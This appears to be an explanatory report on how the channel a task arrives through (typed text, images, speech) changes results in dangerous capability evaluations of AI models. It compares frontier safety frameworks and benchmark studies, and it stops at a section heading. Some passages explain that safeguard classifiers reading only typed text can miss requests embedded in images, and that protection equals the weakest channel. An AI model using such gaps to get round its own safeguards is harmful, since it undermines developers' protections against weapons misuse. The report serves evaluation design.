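# Differences between input channels in dangerous capability evaluations of AI models

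## What is an input channel, and why can a dangerous capability test miss one?

An input channel is the form in which a task reaches an AI model, such as text, image, audio, video or structured data. Structured data is machine-readable content such as tables, JSON, chemical notation, genetic sequences and protein structure files. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a scheme for documenting AI tests, lists similar forms and notes that one capability, such as reasoning, can be tested through several of them. A user might ask about a failed experiment by typing, speaking or sending a photograph of the bench, and the same model may solve the problem in one form but fail or refuse in another. Developers' tests for dangerous capabilities use only some of the channels open to users, so they may miss a capability that appears only in the others.

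Dangerous capability evaluations measure whether a model can do things that would help cause severe harm, such as weapons development or cyberattacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, distinguishes them from ordinary benchmarks. A benchmark measures whether a model completes a task, while a dangerous capability evaluation should measure how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular harm. Scores on question sets are only a proxy for this, whichever input channel the test uses. In one study that the primer describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the work.

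Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which their safety policies require stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach, has two. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, so that a response begins before a model reaches a critical level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises automated classifier guards, access controls, bug bounties and tighter security for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

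Crossing a capability threshold brings burdensome safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required its strictest security for work on the model, kept a significant number of training and evaluation jobs paused until they met the new standard, and extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. If a test score is too low, a developer may not take any of these precautions.

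Evaluators therefore put effort into elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance. OpenAI tries to approximate everything an adversary could extract by using the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even so, it treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Google cautions that outsiders may work much harder to elicit a capability than the developer did to assess it.

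Neither company mentions the input channel in its account of elicitation, though it belongs there as much as scaffolds do. Google lists modality among the characteristics it considers when deciding whether an updated model needs a new assessment. This covers which kinds of input the model accepts, but doesn't specify which channels the test questions will use.

### How a task gets into a model

A language model computes on vectors, which are lists of numbers. Text takes the fewest steps to turn into vectors. A tokenizer cuts it into tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has its own vector. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), a report on a multimodal model from Alibaba, describes a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens.

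Images and sound have no fixed vocabulary of tokens as text does. In most designs, a separate neural network called an encoder turns them into vectors, and an adapter then projects these into the same space as the text vectors. Qwen3.8-Omni first converts sound into a spectrogram, which records the energy in 128 frequency bands over time, and its audio encoder then produces about one vector for every 160 milliseconds. *Sema* (2026), which describes a system for sending media to AI agents over a network, calls it a common misconception that models take in everything as discrete tokens. Image and audio encoders usually output a sequence of continuous values.

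The encoder therefore limits the information available to the rest of the model. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of open-weight models from Google DeepMind, lists 70, 140, 280, 560 and 1,120 vectors as the possible limits for one image. Whichever limit is used, it is the same for a page of dense figures as for a simple photo. The team also kept the encoders frozen during pre-training, so the language model had to learn to use their existing outputs.

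One member of the family, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, has no encoders. Simple projections turn patches of 48 by 48 pixels and raw 40-millisecond slices of sound into vectors, and the model's own layers have to do the rest of the translation. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) probed the model layer by layer and found that its first three layers almost perfectly reconstruct the spectral energies that other systems compute beforehand.

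Structured data usually reaches the model as text. The tokenizer splits a JSON record, a chemical string or a sequence of bases as it would split prose, often at points with no chemical meaning. The model can also open a file with a tool, such as a short program, in which case it receives only what the tool returns. Some files can't be read at all. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark of multimodal models, has a category for partial support, such as a model that accepts .txt and .pdf documents but not .docx. A test that pastes a table into the prompt may be poor evidence of how the model handles the same table as an upload.

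How a model receives speech depends largely on the product around it. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes three arrangements. A single model can interpret the audio directly; a live voice model can hold the conversation and pass the reasoning to a separate backend; or a chained pipeline can transcribe the speech, give the transcript to a text model and read the reply aloud. The chained arrangement lets a developer run policy checks on the transcript before the text model responds. All three let a caller talk to an AI, but they are different systems to evaluate, and in the chained one the model under test never receives audio. A speaker in a talk published by AI Engineer also said that chaining brings "some lossiness" in the meaning of the conversation.

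### Competence, refusal and screening

A model may give no useful answer to an image because it cannot do the task in that form, because it can but refuses, or because a safeguard classifier (a separate automated system that screens inputs or outputs) blocked the exchange. Competence, refusal and screening can each vary independently by channel.

Developers build the protective layers separately, and these layers may work on different kinds of data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes trained refusals in the model, system-level classifiers, and detection after the fact. A classifier that processes only typed text can't detect a request contained in a picture. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, which inspect a model's internal activity and so need no transcript, but testing is needed to establish whether they perform equally well on requests from every channel.

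*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, argues for keeping measurements such as hazardous knowledge and refusal rate separate. Measuring only hazardous knowledge overstates the risk, since a model may hold the facts but refuse to give them, while measuring only refusals understates it, since a model may refuse most requests but give actionable help on the few it answers. *FUSE* makes this argument about measures, but it also applies to input channels. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates don't measure what Astra could do with the requests, and OpenAI doesn't break them down by channel.

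Confusing refusal with inability can distort a comparison between channels. If a model answers a typed question but refuses the same question as an image, a plain accuracy score records one success and one failure, and the model seems unable to read the image. Evaluators avoid this by using a helpful-only model, a version with refusal training removed or reduced. They then have to check its refusal rate in each channel, because a model that almost never refuses typed questions may still refuse images or speech.

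### The strongest channel and the weakest

Let C(c) stand for a model's capability in channel c, measured without refusals. A user who can choose the channel does not have to use the one the evaluators used. So:

C(text) ≤ max C(c) ≤ what the user can obtain

where the maximum runs over all the channels the model accepts. The first inequality holds because no member of a set exceeds the set's maximum. The second leaves room for users who combine channels or switch between them. A score from any single channel is thus a lower bound on what such a user can get. This is a special case of OpenAI's caution about elicitation, and perhaps a cheap one to exploit, since uploading a picture takes less skill than building a scaffold.

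The bound means that a model may be more capable than its text results indicate, by an unknown amount. If the model crosses a capability threshold on text alone, its results with images can't change that conclusion. But if it falls short on text, the question stays open until someone tests the other channels or shows that they are weaker.

To measure the difference between channels, evaluators need paired items, which are tasks presented in two or more channels with the same information. For n paired items, let sᵢ(c) be 1 if the model solves item i in channel c and 0 otherwise. The accuracy in channel c, A(c), is the average of sᵢ(c) over the n items.

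| Score | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Channel gap | A(text) − A(c) | Positive when the model does better on text |
| Best-channel score | max A(c) over channels | Highest accuracy in any single channel |
| Any-channel score | average over items of max sᵢ(c) | Share of items solved in at least one channel |

The any-channel score is always at least as high as the best-channel score, because every item solved in the best channel also counts toward the any-channel score. It is higher when the model solves items in another channel that it misses in the best one. A channel gap of zero can therefore be misleading, because the model may solve as many questions from text as from images, but not the same ones.

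Which of the two scores better describes a threat depends on the user. The best-channel score fits someone who settles on one channel, while the any-channel score fits someone who tries them all and can recognise a correct answer. This is often realistic in cybersecurity, where an exploit either runs or fails. A novice with several conflicting laboratory protocols would find it much harder to tell which is correct, so the any-channel score probably overstates the danger in that case. The any-channel score also includes lucky guesses, because each extra channel is another attempt, and the statistical analysis has to correct for this.

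Let P(c) be the share of hazardous requests that refusal and screening together stop in channel c. A user who can choose the channel can pick the one where P(c) is lowest, so protection against that user is the minimum of P(c). A high average across channels can hide a weak one, especially if most of the test requests are typed, because the average is then close to the text figure.

A model may be most capable in one channel and least protected in another. If refusals and blocks fall evenly on the questions a model would get right and those it would get wrong, the usable help in a channel is roughly C(c) × (1 − P(c)), where C(c) is the model's capability in channel c and P(c) is the share of requests refused or blocked. The main concern is the channel where this product is largest. If a model misreads most diagrams, it provides little usable help even when it fails to refuse them. Once a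 later version reads diagrams well, the same failure to refuse starts to matter, even though the safeguards haven't changed.

### When one channel is enough

A text-only test can still be sound. If text is the model's strongest channel for the tasks in question, C(text) equals the maximum, so the best-channel score is the same as the text score. There is some reason to expect this often. The Qwen Team writes that spoken queries remain harder for its model than their text counterparts, even though text made up only 1.1 trillion of the roughly 2.5 trillion tokens in the main pre-training stage. But this is one developer's remark about audio. Whether text is also strongest for virology or network diagrams needs to be tested with paired items in that field.

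A text test can also cover another input channel if converting the input to text loses nothing the task needs. For example, a transcript preserves a spoken question whose content lies entirely in its words. A chained voice product transcribes speech before passing it to the model, so the text score also applies to speech, apart from the effect of transcription errors. When a model takes audio directly, a text test can pose the same question, but the model may do better on the spoken version.

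Converting an input from one form to another often loses more information than it seems to. In *OmniVinci*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated captions for a video about deep-sea exploration. The caption based only on the pictures misidentified the subject as human technology, and the one based only on the soundtrack misidentified it as the Earth's interior. Replacing a photograph with a written description in an evaluation risks the same kind of error. The description can also make the task too easy, because an expert who writes it may pick out the one telling detail and so do the hardest part for the model.

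Both problems are likely in laboratory troubleshooting. Many questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of such tasks, include images. If a task has no faithful written version, a text-only evaluation leaves it out rather than underestimating the model's ability at it.

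## How much does performance change when a task arrives as an image?

Models usually do a little worse on a task that arrives as an image than on the same task typed as text. The strongest models often lose between one and ten percentage points, while some smaller open-weight models lose more than sixty. On a few tasks, models do better with the image version. When the image contains only text, misreading accounts for little of the loss. Models can usually transcribe the words correctly, but they reason less well from the image than from the typed version.

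Almost all of this evidence comes from ordinary tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge, so applying it to dangerous capabilities takes some extrapolation.

### The same question, typed and as a picture

The simplest way to make paired items is to render a typed question as an image. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reading, Not Thinking* with five text benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) and HumanEval (Python programming). They added two benchmarks built on images of real documents. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

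The models received the questions in five ways:

- plain typed text
- one picture containing everything, including the instruction
- a picture of the question, with the instruction typed beside it
- a picture, with a request to transcribe it and then answer in the same response
- a picture to transcribe, after which the transcript went back to the same model as a typed question

The accuracies (in percent) on GPQA and GSM8K show how much the effect depends on the model and the task.

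| Model | GPQA, typed | GPQA, picture | GSM8K, typed | GSM8K, picture | GSM8K, picture with typed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.25 | 80.13 | 95.83 | 96.51 | 85.14 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 42.63 | 34.60 | 95.30 | 95.30 | 95.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 42.41 | 43.97 | 95.07 | 94.92 | 4.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.75 | 35.04 | 93.56 | 30.71 | 39.58 |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.71 | 32.81 | 78.01 | 42.53 | 49.51 |
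| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.15 | 30.58 | 19.48 | 24.79 | 20.24 |
| Pixtral-12B | 31.25 | 27.23 | 3.79 | 8.11 | 4.93 |

GPT-5.2 performs almost the same when the whole task arrives as an image. Its text and image scores on GPQA differ by 1.1 points, or five questions out of 448. On MMLU it drops from 92.33% to 90.93%, and it solves all 164 HumanEval problems in both formats. The open-weight models vary much more. Qwen3-VL-8B loses 63 points on GSM8K, while InternVL3.5-8B loses none. InternVL3-8B drops from 59.83% to 33.93% on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

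Qwen2.5-VL-32B solves about 95% of the GSM8K problems when everything is typed or everything is in the picture, but only 4.47% when the problem is in the picture and the instruction is typed (last column). The model can evidently read these problems and do the arithmetic, so the mixed format itself must cause the failure. One plausible guess is that this format resembles the visual question-answering data common in training, where the expected answer is a word or two. Sun and colleagues advise developers against relying on such short answers.

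The mixed format also lowered GPT-5.2's score by about 11 points on GSM8K and from 100% to 71.34% on HumanEval. People commonly use pictures this way, attaching one and typing a question. An evaluator who tested only typed questions and questions shown entirely as images would have found Qwen2.5-VL-32B equally good at GSM8K in both, and missed its sharp drop in the mixed format.

### Pages from real documents

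The effect was reversed on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. Sun and colleagues gave the models each paper either as typed text or as images of its original PDF pages. All five models they report for this comparison did better with the page images. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 51.92% with the text and 77.25% with the images.

Sun and colleagues removed the questions that depend on tables or figures, but the page images still showed the tables, figures and layout, which the typed text lacked. They also tested the typed text rendered as images, which helps to separate the effect of the image format from that of the extra content. GPT-5.2 still scored about 71% on the rendered text, so the extra content of the original pages can explain only about 6 points of its 25-point gain. The extra content explains nearly all of the gain for InternVL3-8B, which scored 44.02% on typed text,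 44.64% on the rendered text and 54.43% on the original pages.

A separate doubt is that these accuracies come from another model, GPT-5, which judged each answer as correct, partly correct or wrong. The older measure for QASPER, F1, is based on the words an answer shares with the reference answer. On the full set of questions, GPT-5.2's judged accuracy was 20 points higher with page images than with typed text, but its F1 was slightly lower (28.28 against 29.18). Sun and colleagues consider F1 a poor fit for free-form answers, and they may well be right, but a 20-point gain that disappears under another measure is weak evidence that page images are the better channel. It is still reason enough for evaluators to check before assuming that typed text gives the best-channel score on long documents.

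On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the information was unequal in the other direction, because the images were screenshots of Wikipedia pages whose wording could differ from the benchmark passage. InternVL3.5-8B scored 98% with typed text and 84% with screenshots. When Sun and colleagues rendered the original passage as an image and typed the instruction, average accuracy across the seven models was 5.1 points higher than with typed text. The test covers only 100 questions, but the apparent weakness with images on SQuAD seems to come largely from mismatched content.

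### Reading the words and reasoning from them

A model could lose accuracy on a rendered question because it misreads the words, or because it reads them and then reasons badly. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, separate the two with a third condition, in which the model transcribes the picture and then answers from its own transcript. The channel gap then splits into two parts:

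A(text) − A(image) = [A(text) − A(transcript)] + [A(transcript) − A(image)]

The first bracket is the reading loss, which is how much the model loses by working from its own transcript instead of the original text. The second is the reasoning loss, which remains even though the model could have transcribed the words. Lau and colleagues measured both on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, running each test three times.

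| Model | Typed | Own transcript | Picture | Reading loss | Reasoning loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 44.7 | 37.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 52.9 | 39.9 | −2.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 64.8 | 58.3 | −1.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 76.4 | 70.9 | −0.9 | 5.5 |

The reading loss is close to zero for all four models, so nearly the whole gap is reasoning loss. Lau and colleagues also point out that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers on the pictures came with a correct transcription. The transcript condition is much better evidence of reasoning loss than this figure, because the model transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly, and most answers, right or wrong, would come with a correct transcription.

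Sun and colleagues found the same pattern with their two-step transcription. On GSM8K, it brought Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy back up from 30.71% to 94.77%, and InternVL3-8B's from 42.53% to 87.87%. Across models and tasks, the number of transcription errors had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.163), though a few misread tokens, such as an operator in an equation, could still lower accuracy without much changing the average error rate. The two-step procedure can also reduce accuracy. GPT-5.2 scored 96.51% on the GSM8K pictures but 68.16% with transcription, so evaluators can't rely on it to get a model's best performance.

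### Why models reason less from a picture

Sun and colleagues attribute the drop in performance mainly to models leaving out written reasoning. On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters in answer to a typed problem and 32 in answer to a picture of it. In one example, it solved a typed problem about a hiker's average speed step by step, but gave only a wrong number when shown the problem as a picture. They report that most of the models they tested gave answers between 8.6 and 85 times shorter for pictures than for text.

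They then classified 5,245 errors by type. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors on typed questions and 16.7% of those on image questions, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. This would be consistent with models recalling facts as well as before but no longer writing out their calculations. However, the difference in calculation errors was no longer statistically significant once they compared errors within the same model and benchmark, so it is weak evidence for that explanation.

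The interventions are more persuasive. Adding a request to think step by step to the image itself, without any training, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on GSM8K from 30.71% to 86.96% and InternVL3-8B's from 42.53% to 70.58%. Pixtral-12B rose from 8.11% to 73.24%, far above the 3.79% it had scored on typed problems. That typed score was also well below what the model could achieve, because it had skipped the working there too. A channel gap calculated from two such scores is almost useless for judging what the model can do.

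Sun and colleagues also reduced the gap with a training method called self-distillation. They collected a model's own worked solutions to typed problems, kept those that reached the right answer, and trained the model to produce each solution from a picture of its problem. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on GSM8K pictures rose to 92.72%, while its accuracy on typed problems stayed about the same. Training InternVL3-8B on GSM8K also raised its accuracy on MMLU pictures from 33.93% to 68.00%. The encoder that processes images stayed frozen during training, so the language model must already have been receiving the necessary information.

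Short answers can't fully explain the drop, though. InternVL3-8B wrote slightly more for GSM8K pictures than for typed problems (142 words against 131) and still scored 35 points lower on the pictures. It often copied out the picture in its answers, on other questions too, so answer length is a poor measure of reasoning. Lau and colleagues report that they ruled out output length as the cause of the gap they measured.

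The two studies' results seem to differ because of their prompts. Lau and colleagues attached a reasoning instruction to every question, whereas the standard prompts in the other study asked for a final answer in a set format. Models seem to skip the working on image questions unless asked for it, which can lower their scores by tens of points. Even when asked, they score a few points lower on images than on typed text. For example, when Qwen3-VL-8B was asked to think step by step in the other study, it still scored 6.6 points lower on images than on typed questions from GSM8K, and Lau and colleagues found a gap of 4.7 points on MATH-500.

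For a dangerous capability evaluation, the first effect is a failure to elicit what the model can do. A one-sentence request in the prompt can remove much of this effect, and a user could add that request as easily as an evaluator could. An image score obtained without such a request may therefore be far too low.

### Fonts, shapes and resolution

The visual style of the text also affects performance. Sun and colleagues rendered the same questions in a default font, inverted colours, a monospaced font and a handwriting font, and found that style changed accuracy by up to 38 points. Of 60 comparisons with the default, 38 showed a statistically significant difference. Handwriting was the only style that lowered accuracy on average. Again, misreading doesn't seem to be the main reason. In a small check, two models transcribed the handwriting with word error rates of 0.9% to 6.1%, and their transcription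 errors did not predict which questions they got wrong.

Most models handled images at half the original resolution but did much worse below that. In the MATH-500 tests, forcing the image into a square increased the average gap from 7.2 to 10.8 points. The channel gap therefore depends partly on how the image is made, so two laboratories could give the same questions to the same model and report different gaps because one used a less familiar font.

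### Replacing words with natural pictures

A user who wants help with an object is more likely to send a photo of it than a picture of text. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this case by replacing individual words in MMLU questions with pictures of what the words refer to. In a question about drawing aces from a pack of cards, for example, pictures replace "cards" and "aces" while the rest stays typed. The resulting benchmark has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each.

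All 42 models tested did worse with pictures. The gap ranged from 4.2 to 47.4 points and averaged 19.6. In a detailed comparison of nine models, the gap was 13.5 points for questions with one picture and around 20 for questions with more than one.

Hua and colleagues used two controls to help locate the difficulty. They first restored the words and added blank white images of the same size, which changed accuracy by no more than one point, so the extra input length had little effect. They then replaced each word with a picture of the written word. This lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 7.0 points for seven of the nine models, and the natural pictures accounted for 72% to 95% of those models' total drop. GPT-5.1 scored 98.0% on typed questions, 97.6% with rendered words and 90.3% with natural pictures. For the two weakest models, almost all of the drop occurred with the rendered words.

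Natural pictures lower performance more partly because they are less exact than words. A picture of a beaker, for example, could also stand for glassware, a laboratory or a measurement. Hua and colleagues filtered out pictures that seemed unclear, and kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash could still answer from its own captions of the pictures. Even so, two people who had to pick the intended concept from four options were right 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. If such errors were independent, roughly a third of the questions would contain at least one picture that a person would get wrong. The two people's errors were concentrated in specialist subjects, particularly virology and chemistry. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities would most like to make paired items in these fields, but a picture and a word are least likely to be equivalent there.

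The selection of questions also tends to enlarge the gap. Hua and colleagues kept a question only if Gemini 2.0 Flash failed it without the words that the pictures replaced, so every set of pictures carries information needed for the answer. When they rebuilt the benchmark with GPT-5 mini as the filter, the ranking of nine models stayed the same, but Gemini 3 Flash's gap rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the size of any one gap. Across eight models, the gap on this benchmark also had almost no correlation with the gap on chemical and other formal notation.

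Asking models to reason step by step helped less than it did with rendered text. This widened Qwen3-VL-4B's gap by about 3 points and narrowed the 8-billion-parameter version's gap by a similar amount. Perhaps this is because extra reasoning can't correct the mistake when a model misidentifies an object at the start. Models trained to reason at length, however, had smaller gaps, averaging 10.1 points against 25.5 for the others.

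### Several pictures at once

Simple shapes avoid most of the ambiguity of natural pictures. For *TwinICL*, Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 38 tasks from sequences of 12 shapes, presenting each sequence either as names ("pentagon, heart, square") or as a picture. The model sees solved examples and must work out the hidden rule, such as reversing the sequence or naming its second shape. With 16 examples, six open-weight models averaged 20 points lower on the pictures than on the names.

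Some of the small gaps in this study are misleading. On tasks that involve judging whether two neighbouring shapes match, the models scored about the same in both channels because they were near chance in both. A gap near zero is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy in each channel.

Xue and colleagues then examined five tasks where the gap was large. They told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the rule, showed it a single sequence and left its extended reasoning off. It scored 100% on names and 81% on pictures. Adding 16 other pictures without their answers lowered the picture score to 65.8% but left the name score at 100%. Including the answers raised the picture score to 93.2%. The additional pictures did not lower the picture score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which rose from 45.4% to 54.6%, so the effect of extra images depends on the model.

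GPT-5.4 scored 67.8% on names and 59.4% on pictures in the original task, where it had to discover the rule from the examples. With extended reasoning and a general instruction to look for a shared rule, it scored 100% and 99%. With the same help, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 94.6% on names but only 61.8% on pictures. It reached 97% on pictures when a caption named the shapes in each one. Most of GPT-5.4's apparent visual weakness was therefore due to how it was elicited, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B still had trouble identifying the shapes in the images.

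### Fine-tuning can change which questions a model finds easier

Developers often fine-tune a model before testing it, either to reduce refusals or to draw out a capability. A study of reactor operators' exams suggests that fine-tuning can change the gap between a model's performance on text and on images. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on 14 past exams from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Of the 697 questions, 561 were text only and 136 came with a figure.

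They then trained the model on 3,577 other exam questions with worked explanations from a stronger model. They updated only the language part of the model and froze the image encoder and the layer connecting the two. In some versions of the test, they also gave the model relevant passages from engineering handbooks, a technique called retrieval.

| Version of the model | Text-only questions | Questions with a figure | Difference |
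|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no retrieval | 47.24 | 71.32 | −24.1 |
| Original, with retrieval | 62.21 | 62.50 | −0.3 |
| Fine-tuned, no retrieval | 78.07 | 65.44 | +12.6 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 82.53 | 68.38 | +14.1 |

Without retrieval, the original model did 24.1 points better on questions with figures than on those without, while the fine-tuned model did 12.6 points worse. With retrieval, the original model did 0.3 points better on questions with figures, while the fine-tuned model did 14.1 points worse. The best fine-tuned version used retrieval, so comparing it with the original model without retrieval mixes the effects of two changes.

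These differences are not channel gaps, because the two groups contain different questions. Figures are also much more common in questions about plant components than in those about reactor theory. The study therefore can't show that the original model was better at reading diagrams than text, but it can show how scores in each group changed after the same training. Nearly all the change was in the text-only questions, where scores rose 31 points without retrieval. Scores on the questions with figures fell 6 points, which is within the margin of error of about 8 points for so small a group.

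The original score of 47.24% looks low for this model, which scored 76.1% on typed graduate-level science questions in Lau and colleagues' tests. Perhaps it was answering the typed exam questions with little step-by-step reasoning, and the worked explanations taught it to do more. If so, the low score is another case of poor elicitation, this time with typed questions.

Training only the language part doesn't have to favour text. Self-distillation closed the gap even though it also left the image encoder unchanged. This may be because every self-distillation example included a picture, compared with 652 of the 3,577 exam questions. Hua and colleagues offer some support for this. When they trained Qwen2-VL-7B further on text alone, its gap grew from 23.2 to 26.8 points, but when they replaced some words in the same training data with pictures, the gap shrank to 16.7.

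A developer who fine-tunes mostly on text may therefore raise the text score a lot while barely raising the image score. Measurements of the gap on the original model would no longer apply to the fine-tuned one.

### Newer models

The gap has shrunk for most of the leading developers' models, but not all. Hua and colleagues tested several generations on the same questions and measured these accuracies, in percent.

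| Model | Typed | With pictures | Channel gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 69.3 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 95.2 | 85.6 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.2 | 88.7 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8 | 88.8 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6 | 91.4 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.4 | 88.5 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 88.4 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90.4 | 76.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.4 | 75.9 | 19.5 |

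Most of OpenAI's improvement came between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which can reason at length before it answers. Gemini 3 Flash has the smallest gap of all 42 models, but it is no more accurate with pictures than its predecessor. Its gap is smaller because it does worse on typed questions. The cheap Flash-Lite model improved on text but not on pictures, so its gap widened. Greater scale also does not seem to close the gap by itself. Among open-weight models without extended reasoning, ten times as much training computation was associated with a gap only 2.8 points smaller.

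Lau and colleagues ran their rendered questions on three more recent models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.6 Flash. On MATH-500, the average gap between typed and rendered problems was only 2.5 points, but these models get about 96% or 97% of the typed problems right, which leaves little room for a gap in either direction. The gap is still large relative to the number of mistakes. Gemma 4 got 3.3% of the typed problems wrong and 6.0% of the rendered ones.

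On GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of graduate-level science questions, the average gap was 7.5 points. Gemma 4 fell from 76.1% to 66.0%, Qwen3.6-27B from 73.9% to 65.6%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash from 82.0% to 77.8%. Difficult questions don't always produce a large gap, since GPT-5.2's was 1.1 points on the larger GPQA set. None of the five studies tested OpenAI's Astra.

These results favour typed text as the main channel for measuring capability on questions that consist entirely of words. Lau and colleagues found few problems that a model solved as a picture but failed as text, so an any-channel score would probably add little for such questions. The case for text is weaker for long documents, where models sometimes did better with page images, and for tasks that begin with a photograph.

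## How much does performance change when a task is spoken?

A model usually scores 0 to 15 percentage points lower when a task is spoken than when the same task is written. Some models lose much more. Meta's Muse-Spark 1.2 scored 64% on a set of conversations when it read the transcripts and 32% when it heard them. Comparisons between voice assistants and text models show gaps of around 70 points, but these come mostly from differences between the models.

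A live voice assistant receives audio and has to start talking within a second or two. This time pressure comes with most voice products and may affect performance more than the audio does, though it isn't part of the input channel.

### VERA's comparison of voice and text

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (VERA), tested 12 voice systems on 2,931 questions from five text benchmarks. They started with about 22,000 questions and dropped those that needed a diagram, required the listener to remember more than three or four things, or couldn't be read aloud clearly. A language model rewrote the rest for speech (for example, changing "2024" to "twenty twenty-four"), and a speech synthesiser read them aloud.

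They define the voice reasoning gap for a set of tasks T as:

VRG(T) = E[P_text(t) − P_voice(t)]

Here P_text(t) and P_voice(t) are the best accuracies achievable on task t with text and with voice, and E is the average over tasks drawn from T. The formula resembles the channel gap, except that the two accuracies can come from different models. The main comparison is between OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime and its text model GPT-5, at two levels of reasoning effort. GPT-4o is an older text model that doesn't reason at length before answering. All scores are percentages.

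| Questions | GPT-realtime (voice) | GPT-4o (text) | GPT-5, low effort (text) | GPT-5, high effort (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 6.1 | 10.4 | 74.8 | 63.5 |
| Web research | 0.8 | 0.8 | 12.3 | 16.4 |
| Graduate-level science | 13.0 | 21.7 | 42.2 | 50.3 |
| Long documents | 9.3 | 12.2 | 80.8 | 90.5 |
| Factual recall | 27.4 | 37.5 | 48.3 | 49.5 |
| Average | 11.3 | 16.5 | 51.7 | 54.0 |

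Text models scored 74.8% on mathematics, while voice models scored 6.1%. On average, text models scored 54.0% and voice models 11.3%. The gap was much smaller on factual recall, at 48.3% against 27.4%, and speech doesn't explain all of it, because the text models could search the web and GPT-realtime couldn't.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with the amount of reasoning a task needs. The results for mathematics and factual recall fit this conclusion well, but the others are harder to interpret. The gap on web research is small mainly because GPT-5 also failed most of those questions. The largest gap, 71.5 points at low effort, is on long documents, which GPT-realtime received as text. Only a question of about four seconds was spoken, so the audio probably does not explain most of that gap.

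### Speaking before the reasoning is finished

Lin and colleagues propose that a live voice system performs worse because it must commit to its answer too early. A text model can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again before it gives a final answer. A voice system has to begin speaking almost at once and can't retract what it has said, so an early mistake carries through to the end.

Turning on the thinking mode of Audio Flamingo 3, an open-weight model, did not raise its accuracy. Its delay before responding rose from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, while its average accuracy slipped from 1.7% to 1.5%. This is weak evidence against extra thinking time, since the model solved none of the mathematics problems in either mode and may have been too weak to benefit. Qwen2-Audio also solved none of them, even though it produces text and never has to commit to speech, so early commitment can't be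 the only reason these systems did badly.

LiveAnswer is a cascade that transcribes a spoken question, has GPT-5 reason about it, and uses a faster model, Llama-3.3-70B, to turn the reasoning into a spoken answer. It scored 59.1% on mathematics, closing 53 points of the 68.7-point gap between GPT-realtime and GPT-5. Lin and colleagues attribute most of the remaining 15.7 points to inconsistencies introduced by Llama. The true loss from using the cascade could be smaller, because GPT-5 at high effort scored only 63.5% on the same 115 problems.

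The cascade recovered much less elsewhere, averaging 27.0% over the five sets of questions. It matched GPT-5 on web research but scored 0.2% on long documents, where answers had to reproduce exact strings that the narration garbled. It also took an average of 10.5 seconds to start responding, mostly because of transcription.

On mathematics, most of the gap disappears when GPT-5 does the reasoning, even though the user still speaks the question and hears the answer. This is consistent with early commitment causing the gap, but equally consistent with GPT-5 being much better at mathematics than GPT-realtime.

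### Different channels or different models?

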